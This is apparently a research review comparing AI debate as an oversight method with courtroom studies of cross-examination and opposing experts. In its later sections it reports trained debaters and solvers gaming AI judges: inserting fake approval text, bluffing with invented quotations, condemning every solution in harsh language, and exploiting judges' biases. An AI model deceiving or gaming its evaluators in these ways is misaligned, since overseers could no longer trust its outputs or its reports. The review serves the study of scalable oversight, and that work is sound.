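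Before some debates, Carro and colleagues also described a judge whose values conflicted with a model's view, then let the model choose its side. The models often switched to the side the judge would like, but rarely switched without that description. In the original design for AI debate, each debater chooses its own answer. A debater that has information about the judge's prejudices may therefore argue for them, and its choice of side will be weak evidence of what it believes.

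### Emotional appeals to AI jurors

AI judges may respond to a speaker's manner differently from people and from one another. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter*, asked 20 language models to play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. The statements were about 15 sentences long and expressed things like fear, remorse or reasons for the act. Wu scored the severity of each verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

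Between 68% and 86% of verdicts stayed the same, depending on the model. With 15 of the 20 models, the statement made verdicts harsher on average. Alibaba's Qwen3 gave a harsher verdict 19% of the time and a lighter one 11% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Flash more often gave a lighter verdict (15%) than a harsher one (5%).

Wu suggests that jurors may take an emotional appeal as a sign of guilt or inconsistency, as some studies of human jurors have found. But the jurors may also have responded to what the statements said. A defendant who explains why she struck the victim has admitted striking him, and a juror could reasonably convict her of something more serious because of that admission. The changes in verdict also can't be counted as errors, because the cases were deliberately controversial and had no correct verdicts.

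The difference between judge models matters more for debate than the average effect, because a debater could exploit it, as it could a judge's preference for many or few arguments. The debater might learn to appeal to emotion when Gemini 3 Flash is judging and to avoid doing so with Qwen3, whether or not its answer was true.

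## Whether cross-examination and opposing experts expose a wrong argument

A judge who cannot tell from a debater's manner whether it is right has to rely on the opponent to show where it is wrong. The fourth premise of AI debate is that the opponent's reply will do this. In court, the opposing side can reply by cross-examining a witness or calling its own expert, and American courts rely a good deal on both. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for keeping unreliable science out of trials. For doubtful science that is admitted, it named cross-examination, contrary evidence and instructions on the burden of proof as traditional remedies.

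Austin (2013) explained in *Evaluating the Influence of Daubert's Cross-Examination Safeguard on Attorneys' and Jurors' Judgments* that cross-examination protects against flawed science only if the opposing lawyer recognises the flaw and asks questions that expose it, and the jurors learn enough from the answers to judge the science for themselves.

### What questions add to a reply

Suppose a psychologist testifies that people who look away are probably lying, because 80% of the liars in her study did so. The opposing lawyer might first ask whether a study like this needs a comparison group. If the psychologist agrees, the lawyer then asks how many truthful people she tested. If she tested none, the jury learns that she has no evidence that truthful people look away less often than liars. If she now says that no comparison was necessary, the lawyer can read back her earlier answer. The lawyer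 could have made the same point in a speech, but the jury would have had only the lawyer's word for it.

Jurors pay attention to contradictions. Berman, Narby and Cutler (1995) found that mock jurors convicted less often when cross-examination showed that an eyewitness had been inconsistent about the culprit than when the inconsistencies were about the crime scene. This distinction seems sensible, although the experiment did not establish which witnesses were right.

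But a question can also damage a witness's credibility when there is no evidence for what it implies. Kassin, Williams and Saunders (1990) had students read a rape trial in which the cross-examination opened with a question attacking the witness's credibility. When the witness was a psychologist testifying as an expert, the students found the psychologist less credible whether the answer was yes or no, and even when the lawyer withdrew the question after an objection. The same kind of question did not hurt the victim's credibility. Austin suggests that jurors felt able to judge the victim's story for themselves but needed shortcuts to judge the expert's. If so, a judge who cannot follow a debater's argument is especially open to insinuation, which a dishonest debater can use as easily as an honest one.

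### Teaching jurors to spot flawed science

An experiment can separate sensitivity from scepticism only if it puts the same questions to sound and flawed testimony. *Reasoning about scientific evidence* (Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert, 1999) used a case about a hostile work environment. Students heard a psychologist describe research on sexual harassment. In some versions, the research did not measure what the psychologist said it measured. The cross-examiner asked about either the psychologist's qualifications or the research methods.

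The questions about methods did not help the students tell the sound study from the flawed one. They relied on simpler signs instead. For example, they were less persuaded when the people in the study were undergraduates rather than workers. That objection is reasonable, but it is unrelated to whether the study measured the right thing.

Salerno and McCauley (2009) got a more encouraging result from a weaker design. According to the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors' judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 college students listened to a civil trial with one high-quality expert and one low-quality expert, and half the students also heard both experts cross-examined. The low-quality expert, who testified for the defendant, had used too small a sample and no proper control group, and had not published the research. Students who heard the cross-examination found this expert less credible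 and the defendant more to blame.

But the lawyers challenged the bad expert on methods and the good expert only on credibility. Hostile questions about methods might have lowered students' opinion of the good expert just as much. In an AI debate, the honest debater would face such questions, because the dishonest debater gets to question it.

Austin and Kovera (2015) tested whether cross-examination helps jurors recognize a flawed study. Students heard an expert on eyewitness memory whose study either had a control group or lacked one. The cross-examiner either attacked the expert's credentials or used a long series of questions to explain the scientific problem. Students who heard the explanation rated the study as more valid when it had a control group. Austin describes this as the first evidence that cross-examination can protect jurors from unreliable science.

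It is less clear how much the questions added. In one place Austin writes that students who heard the attack on credentials rated both studies equally highly. In another she writes that students noticed the missing control group even without the explanation, and that the explanation only strengthened an existing difference. If the second account is right, the lawyer's questions added much less.

Austin then tried the method on harder flaws. Her mock jurors watched a videotaped civil trial in which a psychologist had given a child an intelligence test. In one flawed version, the test gave less consistent results. In another, the psychologist had tested only children whom school officials already suspected of needing remedial classes. A tester who expects a low score may mark doubtful answers harshly, so researchers try to keep testers "blind" to the expected result. Palo Alto University's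 *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors on valid and reliable evidence?* describes the version she published with Kovera in 2019 under the name Chorn, which had 192 mock jurors.

Under cross-examination in that experiment, the psychologist explained what makes a test valid and reliable, related both ideas to the test she had used, and admitted that her expectations could have made her results invalid. Jurors still rated the flawed testing no lower than the sound testing. It made no difference whether a lawyer or the trial judge asked the questions.

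The materials may explain some of this failure. The psychologist called the less consistent test "average" and the better one "excellent", so a juror could fairly have accepted both. With 192 people spread over several versions of the trial, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. But these explanations don't really apply to the admission about biased testing, which was explicit and concerned a central part of her evidence.

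### Why one lesson worked

The successful cross-examination was longer than the one in 1999, so more explanation may have helped. But that cannot fully account for its success, because the expert in the intelligence-test experiment also explained the problem and applied it to her own work.

The kind of flaw probably matters more. People without scientific training compare things all the time, and once a lawyer asks "compared with what?", most of them can see that a study without a comparison proves little. It is harder to see why a tester's expectations could change a child's score, or why a measure that seems relevant captures something else. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, found that mock jurors in a child-abuse case detected few flaws without help, and the one they could notice was a missing control group. Even then, jurors thought the defendant more likely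 to be guilty if the expert's study had been published, so publication could partly hide the missing control group.

In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, a missing control group in an expert's study affected the verdicts only of jurors who enjoy effortful thinking, as measured by a standard questionnaire. A developer choosing judges for AI debates could use such a questionnaire, though it would not help with flaws that even these jurors miss.

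So cross-examination seems to work best on mistakes that the listener could almost have found alone. This is a problem for the fourth premise, because debate is meant for hard questions, where a weak judge is least likely to recognise a flaw when the opponent points to it. Recursive debate is an attempt to avoid this by narrowing a dispute until the judge can check what remains. The lawyers in these experiments could not do this and had to teach the jurors the principle itself.

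### A second expert

An opposing expert can explain a flaw without the first expert's cooperation. Levett and Kovera (2008) tested this using a written transcript of a child-abuse trial. In different versions, the defence called a psychologist whose research was sound, lacked a control group, or used a fixed question order that could have affected the answers. The prosecution then called no expert, an expert who ignored the defence expert's methods, or an expert who criticised them.

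Mock jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert criticised the methods of the research supporting the defendant. The defendant lost as much support when that research was sound as when it was flawed. Levett and Kovera concluded that a second expert makes jurors sceptical of expert testimony in general, but the jurors may instead have believed the prosecution's expert.

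The same researchers found a little sensitivity to research quality the following year in a sexual-harassment case. According to Austin, when the opposing expert explained why a control group mattered, community members rated research that had one as more valid than research that lacked one. But their verdicts did not change, nor did their view of whether the plaintiff had faced a hostile workplace. In an AI debate, a judge who grasps the flaw but still picks the same winner has not helped the honest side, and training would reward the dishonest debater just as much.

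An opposing expert can even undo the benefit of correct testimony. In an experiment on eyewitness evidence that Cutler and Penrod described in 1995, one expert explained how viewing conditions affect memory, and jurors gave those conditions proper weight. When a second expert stressed the limits of the research, jurors again neglected the conditions and became more suspicious of the identification in general. Devenport and Cutler (2004) found that an opposing expert also lowered mock jurors' opinion of psychology as a science.

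Results on fingerprints look better at first. Mitchell and Garrett (2021), in *Battling to a draw*, gave 1,716 adults eligible for jury service a mock robbery trial. Some heard no fingerprint evidence, some heard a prosecution expert, and others also heard one of three replies from a defence expert. CSAFE's *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary by the research centre that funded the study, gives these results:

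| Fingerprint evidence | Voted to convict | Average estimate of guilt among jurors who thought false convictions worse | Average estimate of guilt among jurors who thought false acquittals worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 49% | 47% |
| Prosecution expert only | 76% | 73% | 81% |
| Reply: the method is subjective and can go wrong | 58% | 60% | 73% |
| Reply: this print is too poor to compare | 38% | 55% | 69% |
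| Reply: this print is not the defendant's | 32% | 48% | 52% |

The prosecution's expert raised the share voting to convict by 52 percentage points. A general warning about error removed about a third of that increase, while an expert who had examined the print and concluded that it was not the defendant's removed about 85%. Jurors who particularly disliked acquitting the guilty were less swayed than others by milder rebuttals such as the general warning, but the expert's finding that the print was not the defendant's did persuade them.

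But the jurors in these trials had no information about which expert was right, so the experiment measured how much a reply changes jurors' votes, not whether it makes them more accurate. Suppose that half of all fingerprint matches are correct and that a vote to convict counts as accepting the match. If defence experts exclude the defendant only when the match is wrong, jurors would accept 76% of correct matches and 32% of wrong ones, and would be right 72% of the time. If a defence expert excludes the defendant in every case, jurors would accept 32% of both kinds and be right half the time, which is no better than with no reply.

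The benefit in this example comes entirely from the defence experts' honesty. Real experts have reputations and some duty to the court, so many would refuse to deny a clear match. An AI debater assigned to deny it has no such reason to refuse. The judge would have to tell the two replies apart by their content, which jurors who heard the psychological experts mostly failed to do.

*Educating Jurors about Forensic Evidence* (Eastwood and Caldwell, 2015) found that a defence expert could counter invalid testimony about hair comparison in a mock trial with 155 jurors. Because the hair testimony was always invalid, this result has the same two possible explanations. *How Cross-Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors' Evaluations of Forensic Science Evidence* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) found that jurors at a county courthouse considered an expert in dental evidence less credible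 after a lawyer had questioned him about subjectivity and bias. The same two explanations are possible for this result.

### How scepticism helps the wrong side

General distrust leaves two debaters in the same order only if both depend equally on the kind of argument the judge has stopped trusting.

Suppose the true answer rests on technical analysis that a judge would rate at 6 points. The false answer has technical analysis worth 3 points and also fits an everyday intuition worth 2, so the true answer leads by 6 to 5. If the debaters' disagreement makes the judge halve the weight of all technical analysis, the intuition keeps its full value because the judge doesn't need an expert to have it. The false answer then leads by 3.5 to 3.

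True answers to hard questions will often be in this position. People use AI debate for questions they cannot answer by intuition, and in some of those cases their intuition is wrong. A dishonest debater can then persuade the judge without winning the technical argument, by making it look like one on which experts disagree. The judge will then fall back on what already seemed plausible.

In a criminal trial, the prosecution bears the burden of proof, so distrust of its fingerprint expert favours acquittal. That outcome is correct only if the defendant is innocent.

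### Flaws that nobody raised

In all of these experiments, the researchers wrote the cross-examiner's questions, whereas real lawyers first have to find the flaw themselves. Kovera and McAuliff (2002) sent employment lawyers across the United States one of eight versions of an expert's proposed testimony each. The study behind the testimony was either sound or had a missing control group, a confound (a second factor that could explain the result) or a biased experimenter. These flaws did not affect how highly the lawyers rated the study.

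Ninety-five per cent of the lawyers said they would try to have the testimony excluded, mostly because they routinely do that with evidence against their client. Only 5% of the objectors mentioned the study's validity, and half of those, about one objector in forty, named the right flaw. If nearly every lawyer objects whatever the quality of the evidence, a trial judge can't use the objection to tell whether the evidence is sound.

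The 95 lawyers in Austin's own study did somewhat better. They rated the less consistent intelligence test lower, but did not write questions that would have exposed the inconsistency. They did not lower their ratings when the tester was biased, but some wrote questions that would have revealed the bias.

Garrett and Neufeld (2009), in *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions*, identified 156 people whom DNA tests cleared after trials that included testimony from forensic analysts, and obtained trial transcripts for 137 of them. In 82 of those 137 trials (60%), an analyst for the prosecution drew conclusions that misstated the data or had no data behind them. The invalid testimony came from 72 analysts working for 52 employers in 25 states.

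At Gary Dotson's 1979 rape trial, one unasked question could have exposed the flaw in the blood evidence. The analyst testified that Dotson and the man who left the semen both had type B blood, which only 11% of white people share. But the sample also contained fluids from the victim, who had type B blood too. Her blood type could have accounted for the whole result, so a lawyer who knew to ask about it could have shown that the test excluded no man. Dotson's accuser later said that she had invented the rape, and in 1989 he became the first American prisoner cleared by DNA testing.

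Defence lawyers rarely challenged such testimony effectively. Defence experts testified in only 19 of the 137 trials, partly because courts often refuse to pay for them. Garrett and Neufeld judged that all 19 gave valid testimony and often pointed out the analysts' mistakes, yet the defendants lost. At Gerald Davis's trial, a test result ruled Davis out as the source of the semen, but the prosecution's analyst, Fred Zain, blamed the result on bacteria. Davis's expert, who was paid $100 for his work on the case, testified that the semen certainly did not come from Davis, but the jury convicted him.

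This sample overstates how often replies fail, because it leaves out any trial in which a good reply led to an acquittal. Most of the trials also took place in the 1980s. Nearly all the convictions were also supported by other evidence, so Garrett and Neufeld do not claim that the invalid testimony caused the verdicts. The transcripts do show that an adversarial procedure can fail to expose an elementary error when one side lacks the knowledge or money to find it.

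Some of these failures should be easier to fix in AI debates. Two copies of one model have the same training, so if one can explain how blood types mask each other, the other probably can too. An AI debate can also give the judge an exact written record, which prevents a failure that occurred at Drew Whitley's trial. The analyst testified that some hair fragments were too small for her to call them consistent with Whitley's hair. The prosecutor then told the jury that she had no doubt they were his. When the defence objected, the trial judge could not remember exactly what she had said, and told the jurors to rely on their own memories.

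### Questioning a saved copy of a debater

A debater can dodge questions even when the opponent knows just as much. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) described experiments at OpenAI in which people debated tricky physics puzzles, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. Free-form debates did not work reliably, even when clever and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater would ignore a question, pretend not to understand it, or take control of the conversation by answering with a new question.

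The researchers then made the debaters focus on one disputed claim per round. This exposed a subtler trick, in which a debater uses a vague word and decides what it meant only after hearing the objection. One of their examples, slightly expanded here, concerns prime numbers. The dishonest debater argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10, so there are five primes up to 10. There are actually four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If the opponent disputes the "two between 5 and 10", the debater says that "between" includes 5, which makes the claim true. If the opponent instead objects that the argument counts 5 twice, the debater says that "between" excludes 5.

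Barnes and colleagues proposed a form of cross-examination that removes the chance to wait. It works as follows:

1. When a debater writes a claim, the system keeps a copy of the debater exactly as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent can later choose that claim and send the copy a question of up to 200 characters.
3. The copy answers in up to 200 characters. It has seen nothing written after the claim, so it cannot tell which objection the opponent is planning.
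4. The opponent can quote the question and answer to the judge in place of an ordinary argument.

In the example, the honest debater asks the copy whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the copy says no, the honest debater attacks the count, since 7 is the only prime left. If it says yes, the honest debater attacks the addition. If the dishonest debater later changes the definition, the judge can see that the two statements contradict each other without knowing anything about primes.

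If an argument contains only one vague word, the opponent can ask for a definition in the open debate. The method becomes useful when an argument contains more vague terms than the judge has time to read about. The opponent questions the saved copy outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes. The saved copy works like an enormous document that explains everything the debater meant, and the opponent can look up any line in it.

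Cross-examination makes debate more powerful in theory. The original theorem covered problems in PSPACE. With cross-examination, ideal debaters can settle problems in NEXP, which includes problems with solutions far too long for anyone to read but that a computer could check given an enormous amount of time. The judge still reads only a short transcript. There is much less practical evidence. Barnes and colleagues reported that the method seemed promising in several examples.

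A saved copy can answer a new question about an old claim, and can do so repeatedly without remembering the previous attempt. No court can question a human witness in this way, because by the time of the trial the witness has talked to lawyers, heard other accounts and perhaps guessed the purpose of each question. A sworn statement from before the trial records an earlier version of the story, but it covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask then.

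Barnes and colleagues had to imitate this with people. In one version, each debater has a partner who leaves the room. If a debater's answer seems to change the meaning of an earlier claim, the opposing team can challenge it. The partner then reads only the debate up to that claim and answers the same question. A member of the opposing team, who has seen the whole debate, tries to guess which answer came from the partner. If the guess is right, the opposing team wins, because an honest pair's answers should be hard to tell apart.

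### What a saved copy cannot reveal

A contradiction shows that something is wrong with a debater's case, but a false case need not contain one. A debater that settles on one false story before making its first claim can answer every question consistently. The opponent then has to show that the story is false, which raises the same difficulties jurors had with flawed science. Training would push debaters in this direction, because a model that often loses through contradictions over thousands of debates will learn to work out its story in advance. Resetting the copy after each debate doesn't prevent this, because the training, which resembles coaching a witness, takes place before the copy exists.

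A copy can also evade a question with a vague reply, such as that the question is badly framed or that the claim is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues thought that a debater must eventually say something specific to support its answer, and that the opponent could then quote the evasive reply. They still expected that any dishonest strategy that defeated cross-examination would probably mix evasion and inconsistency. They had also seen dishonest debaters break a problem down in a misleading way and then say only true things within that framework. Questioning each of those statements would reveal no contradiction.

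The rules also let a debater ask the same question about ten times and quote whichever answer suits it best. This helps to catch a dishonest debater whose answers vary. If a dishonest debater's copy contradicts its case 30% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one contradiction in 97% of cases. But if an honest debater's copy gives a muddled answer 5% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one in 40% of cases, and the dishonest debater can show the judge only that answer. Showing the judge all ten answers would be fairer, because the honest copy would average 0.5 muddled answers per ten and the dishonest copy would average three contradictions.

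Such slips matter because Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that at least one debater never lies or misleads, so convincing evidence of a lie should decide the debate. A judge who follows this rule does not have to weigh two whole cases against each other, which is an advantage over a jury. But the judge still has to tell a lie from a careless answer about something unimportant. In the staged thefts, jurors who heard about a witness's mistakes about trivial details lost more faith in the accurate witnesses than in the inaccurate ones.

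Finally, a copy can reveal only what the debater had in mind when it made the claim. If the argument is so large that neither debater knows where the mistake is, as in the obfuscated-arguments problem, the copy can answer every question honestly and consistently without the opponent learning which step to attack.

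## How judges of AI debates respond to a skilled wrong side

Researchers who run AI debates can know which answer is right and decide which side gets the more persuasive arguments, which most researchers who study real trials can't do. Experiments since 2023 have used this control to test whether added skill helps the true side at least as much as the false one. Some have also trained models against a fixed judge to see whether the models learn to exploit its errors.

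### Debates about a hidden story

The first clear gains came from debates about stories that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues found that judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate between two people, compared with 74% after consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the people, judges did no better with debate (78%) than with consultancy (80%), partly because GPT-4 was worse at misleading them. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer convinced the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time.

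The researchers also looked for the causes of the roughly 25 wrong verdicts in the human debates. In 46% of them, the debater with the right answer had left out important evidence. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that this debater had made, and in 29% the opponent had exploited a false intuition. Rhetoric and style misled the judge in only 8%. Weak arguments for the right answer therefore caused more wrong verdicts than eloquence on the other side, much as lawyers' poor preparation may matter more than eloquence in Philadelphia's murder cases.

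Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters and gave them a tool that marked exact quotations from the story as verified. AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, while human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. The researchers then made the debaters more persuasive. In one version, a debater wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and another model that had not seen the story picked the most convincing draft.

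Across 20 debaters of varying strength, the more persuasive ones had a larger advantage when they argued for the right answer, so judges became more accurate. In consultancy, selecting for persuasiveness made judges less accurate because it helped consultants more when they were wrong. This was good early support for the second premise, but Khan and colleagues limited their conclusion to debates with verified evidence. Without verification, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct.

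Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win debates instead of selecting the best of its drafts. Judges became more accurate when debaters were trained this way, but not when consultants, which argue without an opponent, were trained to persuade.

All these judges lacked a text that the debaters had. In 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic problems where judges saw everything the debaters saw. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller and less consistent on these problems.

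### Persuasive devices in detective stories

Liu and colleagues tested what happens when one side argues in a way that exploits a known bias. They chose four short detective stories about mysteries such as a missing necklace or briefcase. Language models then wrote debates in which one side accused the culprit and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had been most inclined to blame. Each side spoke three times, to set out facts, make its accusation and reply to the other side. The models had to stick to the facts of the story, but the judges could not check whether they did, because they saw only the debate.

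Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a persuasive device, for 68 debates in all. The side accusing the culprit used the device in half of the versions with one, and the side accusing the innocent suspect used it in the other half.

| Device | What the side using it did | Shift in verdicts towards that side |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built its later arguments around the facts it had opened with | 9.2 points |
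| Fallacies | Relied on a flawed form of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 points |
| Jargon | Used legal, forensic or technical-sounding terms | 7.2 points |
| Verbosity | Used more words and supporting detail than it needed | 11.1 points |

In the experiment, 369 people each judged one debate and earned a small bonus if they identified the culprit. The share of judges who sided with the first speaker was 66.9% when that speaker used a device and 49.7% when the second speaker did. On average, using a device shifted judges towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, half the gap between those shares, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. No single device had a statistically significant effect, since only 72 to 76 people judged debates with each one. The study found no evidence that any device worked better than another.

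The judges did poorly even without these devices. The published figures imply that they were right in about 51% of the plain debates and 52% of debates overall, barely better than chance. The figures also imply that judges were right about 60% of the time when the true side used a device and 43% when the false side did, assuming the two groups were about the same size, as planned. The devices seem to have helped the true and false sides about equally.

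This differs from what Khan and colleagues found, but the two studies added different kinds of skill. A debater that picks the best of 16 drafts may find a better quotation, and better quotations are more useful to the side the story supports. Liu and colleagues kept the evidence mostly the same and changed how one side presented it. The exception was verbosity, which came with an extra supporting reason, so length may not account for all of its 11.1 points.

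The researchers created each version by rewriting one side's accusation and reply and leaving the other side's speeches as they were in the plain debate, so the opponent never answered the device. A live opponent could have translated the jargon or named the fallacy. The 8.6 points therefore measure how far presentation moves a judge when the other side ignores it, not whether a reply would undo the effect.

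Liu and colleagues also selected the debates for their effect on AI judges. They showed each version to six language models and kept it only if at least one changed its verdict towards the side with the device and none changed in the other direction. They rewrote any version that failed. Ordinary jargon would probably have less effect than the examples that passed, but training selects arguments in a similar way, and much more intensively. The result suggests that rhetoric chosen for its effect on models can also work on people, which is a concern for any developer who trains debaters against an AI judge and assumes that people would be harder to fool.

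### Speaking order and noticing the device

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the plain debates the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%. Liu and colleagues treated this as an effect of speaking order, but the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could instead reflect which stories were harder. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the accuser spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second.

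There is a little evidence that order mattered. The six language models also judged the four plain debates and sided with the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the first speakers did not obviously have the stronger cases. However, AI judges can have order preferences of their own, as Suttle and Lillis found with legal appeals. Running every story in both orders would show whether order mattered.

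After giving a verdict, the judges said which side had seemed biased in its style or reasoning. The 88 who correctly named the side with the device had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). They seem to have discounted the side with the device even when it was right. They may also have rejected a side for some other reason and then called it biased.

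Judges who knew the device followed it as often as those who did not, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest, but the gap depended heavily on the story. In the necklace story, where the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the carpet and the innocent colonel wore a baggy suit with large pockets, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing football player, those who relied on it did slightly worse than the others. Across all the stories, judges who cited physical evidence still sided with the user of the device 69% of the time.

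### Training against a weaker judge

Liu and colleagues told their models which devices to use, so the study doesn't show whether debaters would discover them on their own. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind let a model learn by trial and error. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), one model's verdicts serve as the reward for training another. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style mathematics problems, and the judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training.

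They compared three ways of training:

1. In single-player training, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it.
2. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that attacked the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
3. In training on true answers, an answer key replaced the judge. This showed roughly the best result that the other two methods could hope to reach.

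In single-player training, the judge accepted more and more solutions, while the solutions' accuracy rose and then fell. The solver had learned to add text that looked like the judge's own commentary approving the solution. Such text appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

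This is judge hacking, which closely matches the worry behind the fifth premise. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploiting an error in the judge may be easier to learn than mathematics, because the same trick works on every question, while each problem needs somewhat different mathematics.

The judge stayed reliable for much longer with a critic, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% in single-player training and 77.3% with the answer key. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods. The gain of 2.1 points is small, and the researchers put more weight on accuracy staying near its peak. A developer with no answer key would not know when to stop single-player training, and could easily continue until the model got worse.

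The comparison was not quite even. To keep training stable with two players, the researchers cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only half of the training examples improved the solver. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in judge hacking. However, both players seem to have stopped improving by about 40% of the way through training, and accuracy did not fall after that.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

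These results depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a limit, its criticisms grew longer, and it soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long responses. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. But a word limit, like a court's limit on the length of written arguments, also restricts honest criticism, and some mathematical errors are hard to explain in 150 words.

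Even with the limit, the critic did not become honest. The researchers had told it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. But it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, and by the end it rarely conceded. It found genuine gaps in the solver's reasoning, but it also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. The judge could usually resist the quibbles.

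A weaker judge could not. When the researchers turned off the judge's step-by-step reasoning and limited its response to fewer than fifty words, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the level with the stronger judge. The solver's replies included bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic, but the judge went back to checking the mathematics.

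The researchers also told the models to mislead. A solver told to give wrong answers soon learned to ignore the instruction, since solving the problem correctly was an easier way to win. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept inventing errors throughout training, and the judge kept believing it, so the reward did not correct the critic's dishonesty.

In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained only the critic, using the answer key. It learned to recognise wrong solutions reasonably well. But when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, it improved slowly. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its verdicts may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from. A critic that can recognise a wrong solution may still be unable to persuade the judge, a problem opposing experts also had with mock jurors.

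### Critics that learned to exploit the judge

In a similar experiment, the critic did much more damage. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with about 30 billion parameters to solve competition mathematics problems and criticise solutions. The weaker judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. In the longer of the two debate formats, the critic spoke, the solver replied, and the critic spoke again.

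After about 50 rounds of training in this format, the judge began to reject correct solutions far more often. The critic had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. It had also learned to say in its first speech that the solution looked correct and then attack it in the last speech, when the solver could no longer answer. A stronger judge, the same Qwen model, also began to reject more correct solutions, but only after more training.

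The solver still kept improving. With the weaker judge, it did better than a solver trained without a critic, though not as well as one trained on true answers. This was possible because Wells and colleagues had the solver try each problem eight times and scored each attempt against the average for that problem. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they are still four times as likely to be accepted as wrong ones, so the solver learns to produce more of them.

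A hostile judge can therefore still train a good solver, as long as it is less hostile to correct answers. But its verdicts would be of little use for checking whether a particular solution is right. The critic would also have learned to mislead, which is awkward because one model plays both solver and critic. Wells and colleagues ran each experiment only once and worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the comparison, so they treat the improvement as an early sign.

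It is unclear whether the critic needs training at all. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) used selection as a substitute for training. A model wrote many solutions and many criticisms of each, and the researchers kept those that did best with a weaker judge. On coding problems, selecting the solutions the judge liked most lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this, but also selecting the most damaging criticisms made no measurable difference. The main experiments covered only 28 problems, so they could have missed a small effect.

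Kenton and colleagues found instead that a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than no critic. The results may differ because Arcadia Alignment kept the best of at most 20 solutions, whereas long training gives a solver many chances to learn what a fixed critic overlooks.

### When a critic helps a weak judge

Elasky and colleagues asked when a critic helps a judge that can see the whole problem. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, without training the debaters. A stronger model proposed a solution, another copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model from the same family decided whether the solution was correct.

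Debate helped with three of the five pairs of models: an Anthropic pair and a Google pair on the logic puzzles, and the larger of two Qwen pairs on programming. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later account that adds mathematics problems, reports gains over consultancy for these pairs of about 11 percentage points on the puzzles and 8 on programming. The smaller Qwen pair and a pair of OpenAI's open-weight models gained almost nothing on programming.

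In the pairs that benefited from debate, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was alone, and the judge checked what the critic said, for instance by running through a suggested test case. In the pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed for the OpenAI pair, the judge had done its own checking in 67% to 82% of those from consultancy, but in 16% to 31% of those from debate.

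A critic can therefore lead a judge to check less. But the reviewed verdicts were all correct, so they don't show how often a judge checked a critic that misled it. In the later account, the judge in the larger Qwen pair had a recall, a measure of how many cases it classified correctly, of 88% when the critic was right and 47% when the critic was wrong. Harder problems explain some of the drop, since those are the ones critics get wrong. But Elasky and colleagues suspected that much of the benefit of having a critic came from judges simply accepting its better-informed opinion.

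Whether debate appears to help also depends on what it is compared with. In mathematics, the OpenAI pair scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy, on a scale that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. But the judge scored 0.750 when it read the solution without any further argument, so debate avoided the harm done by a one-sided defence without improving on the judge's unaided work.

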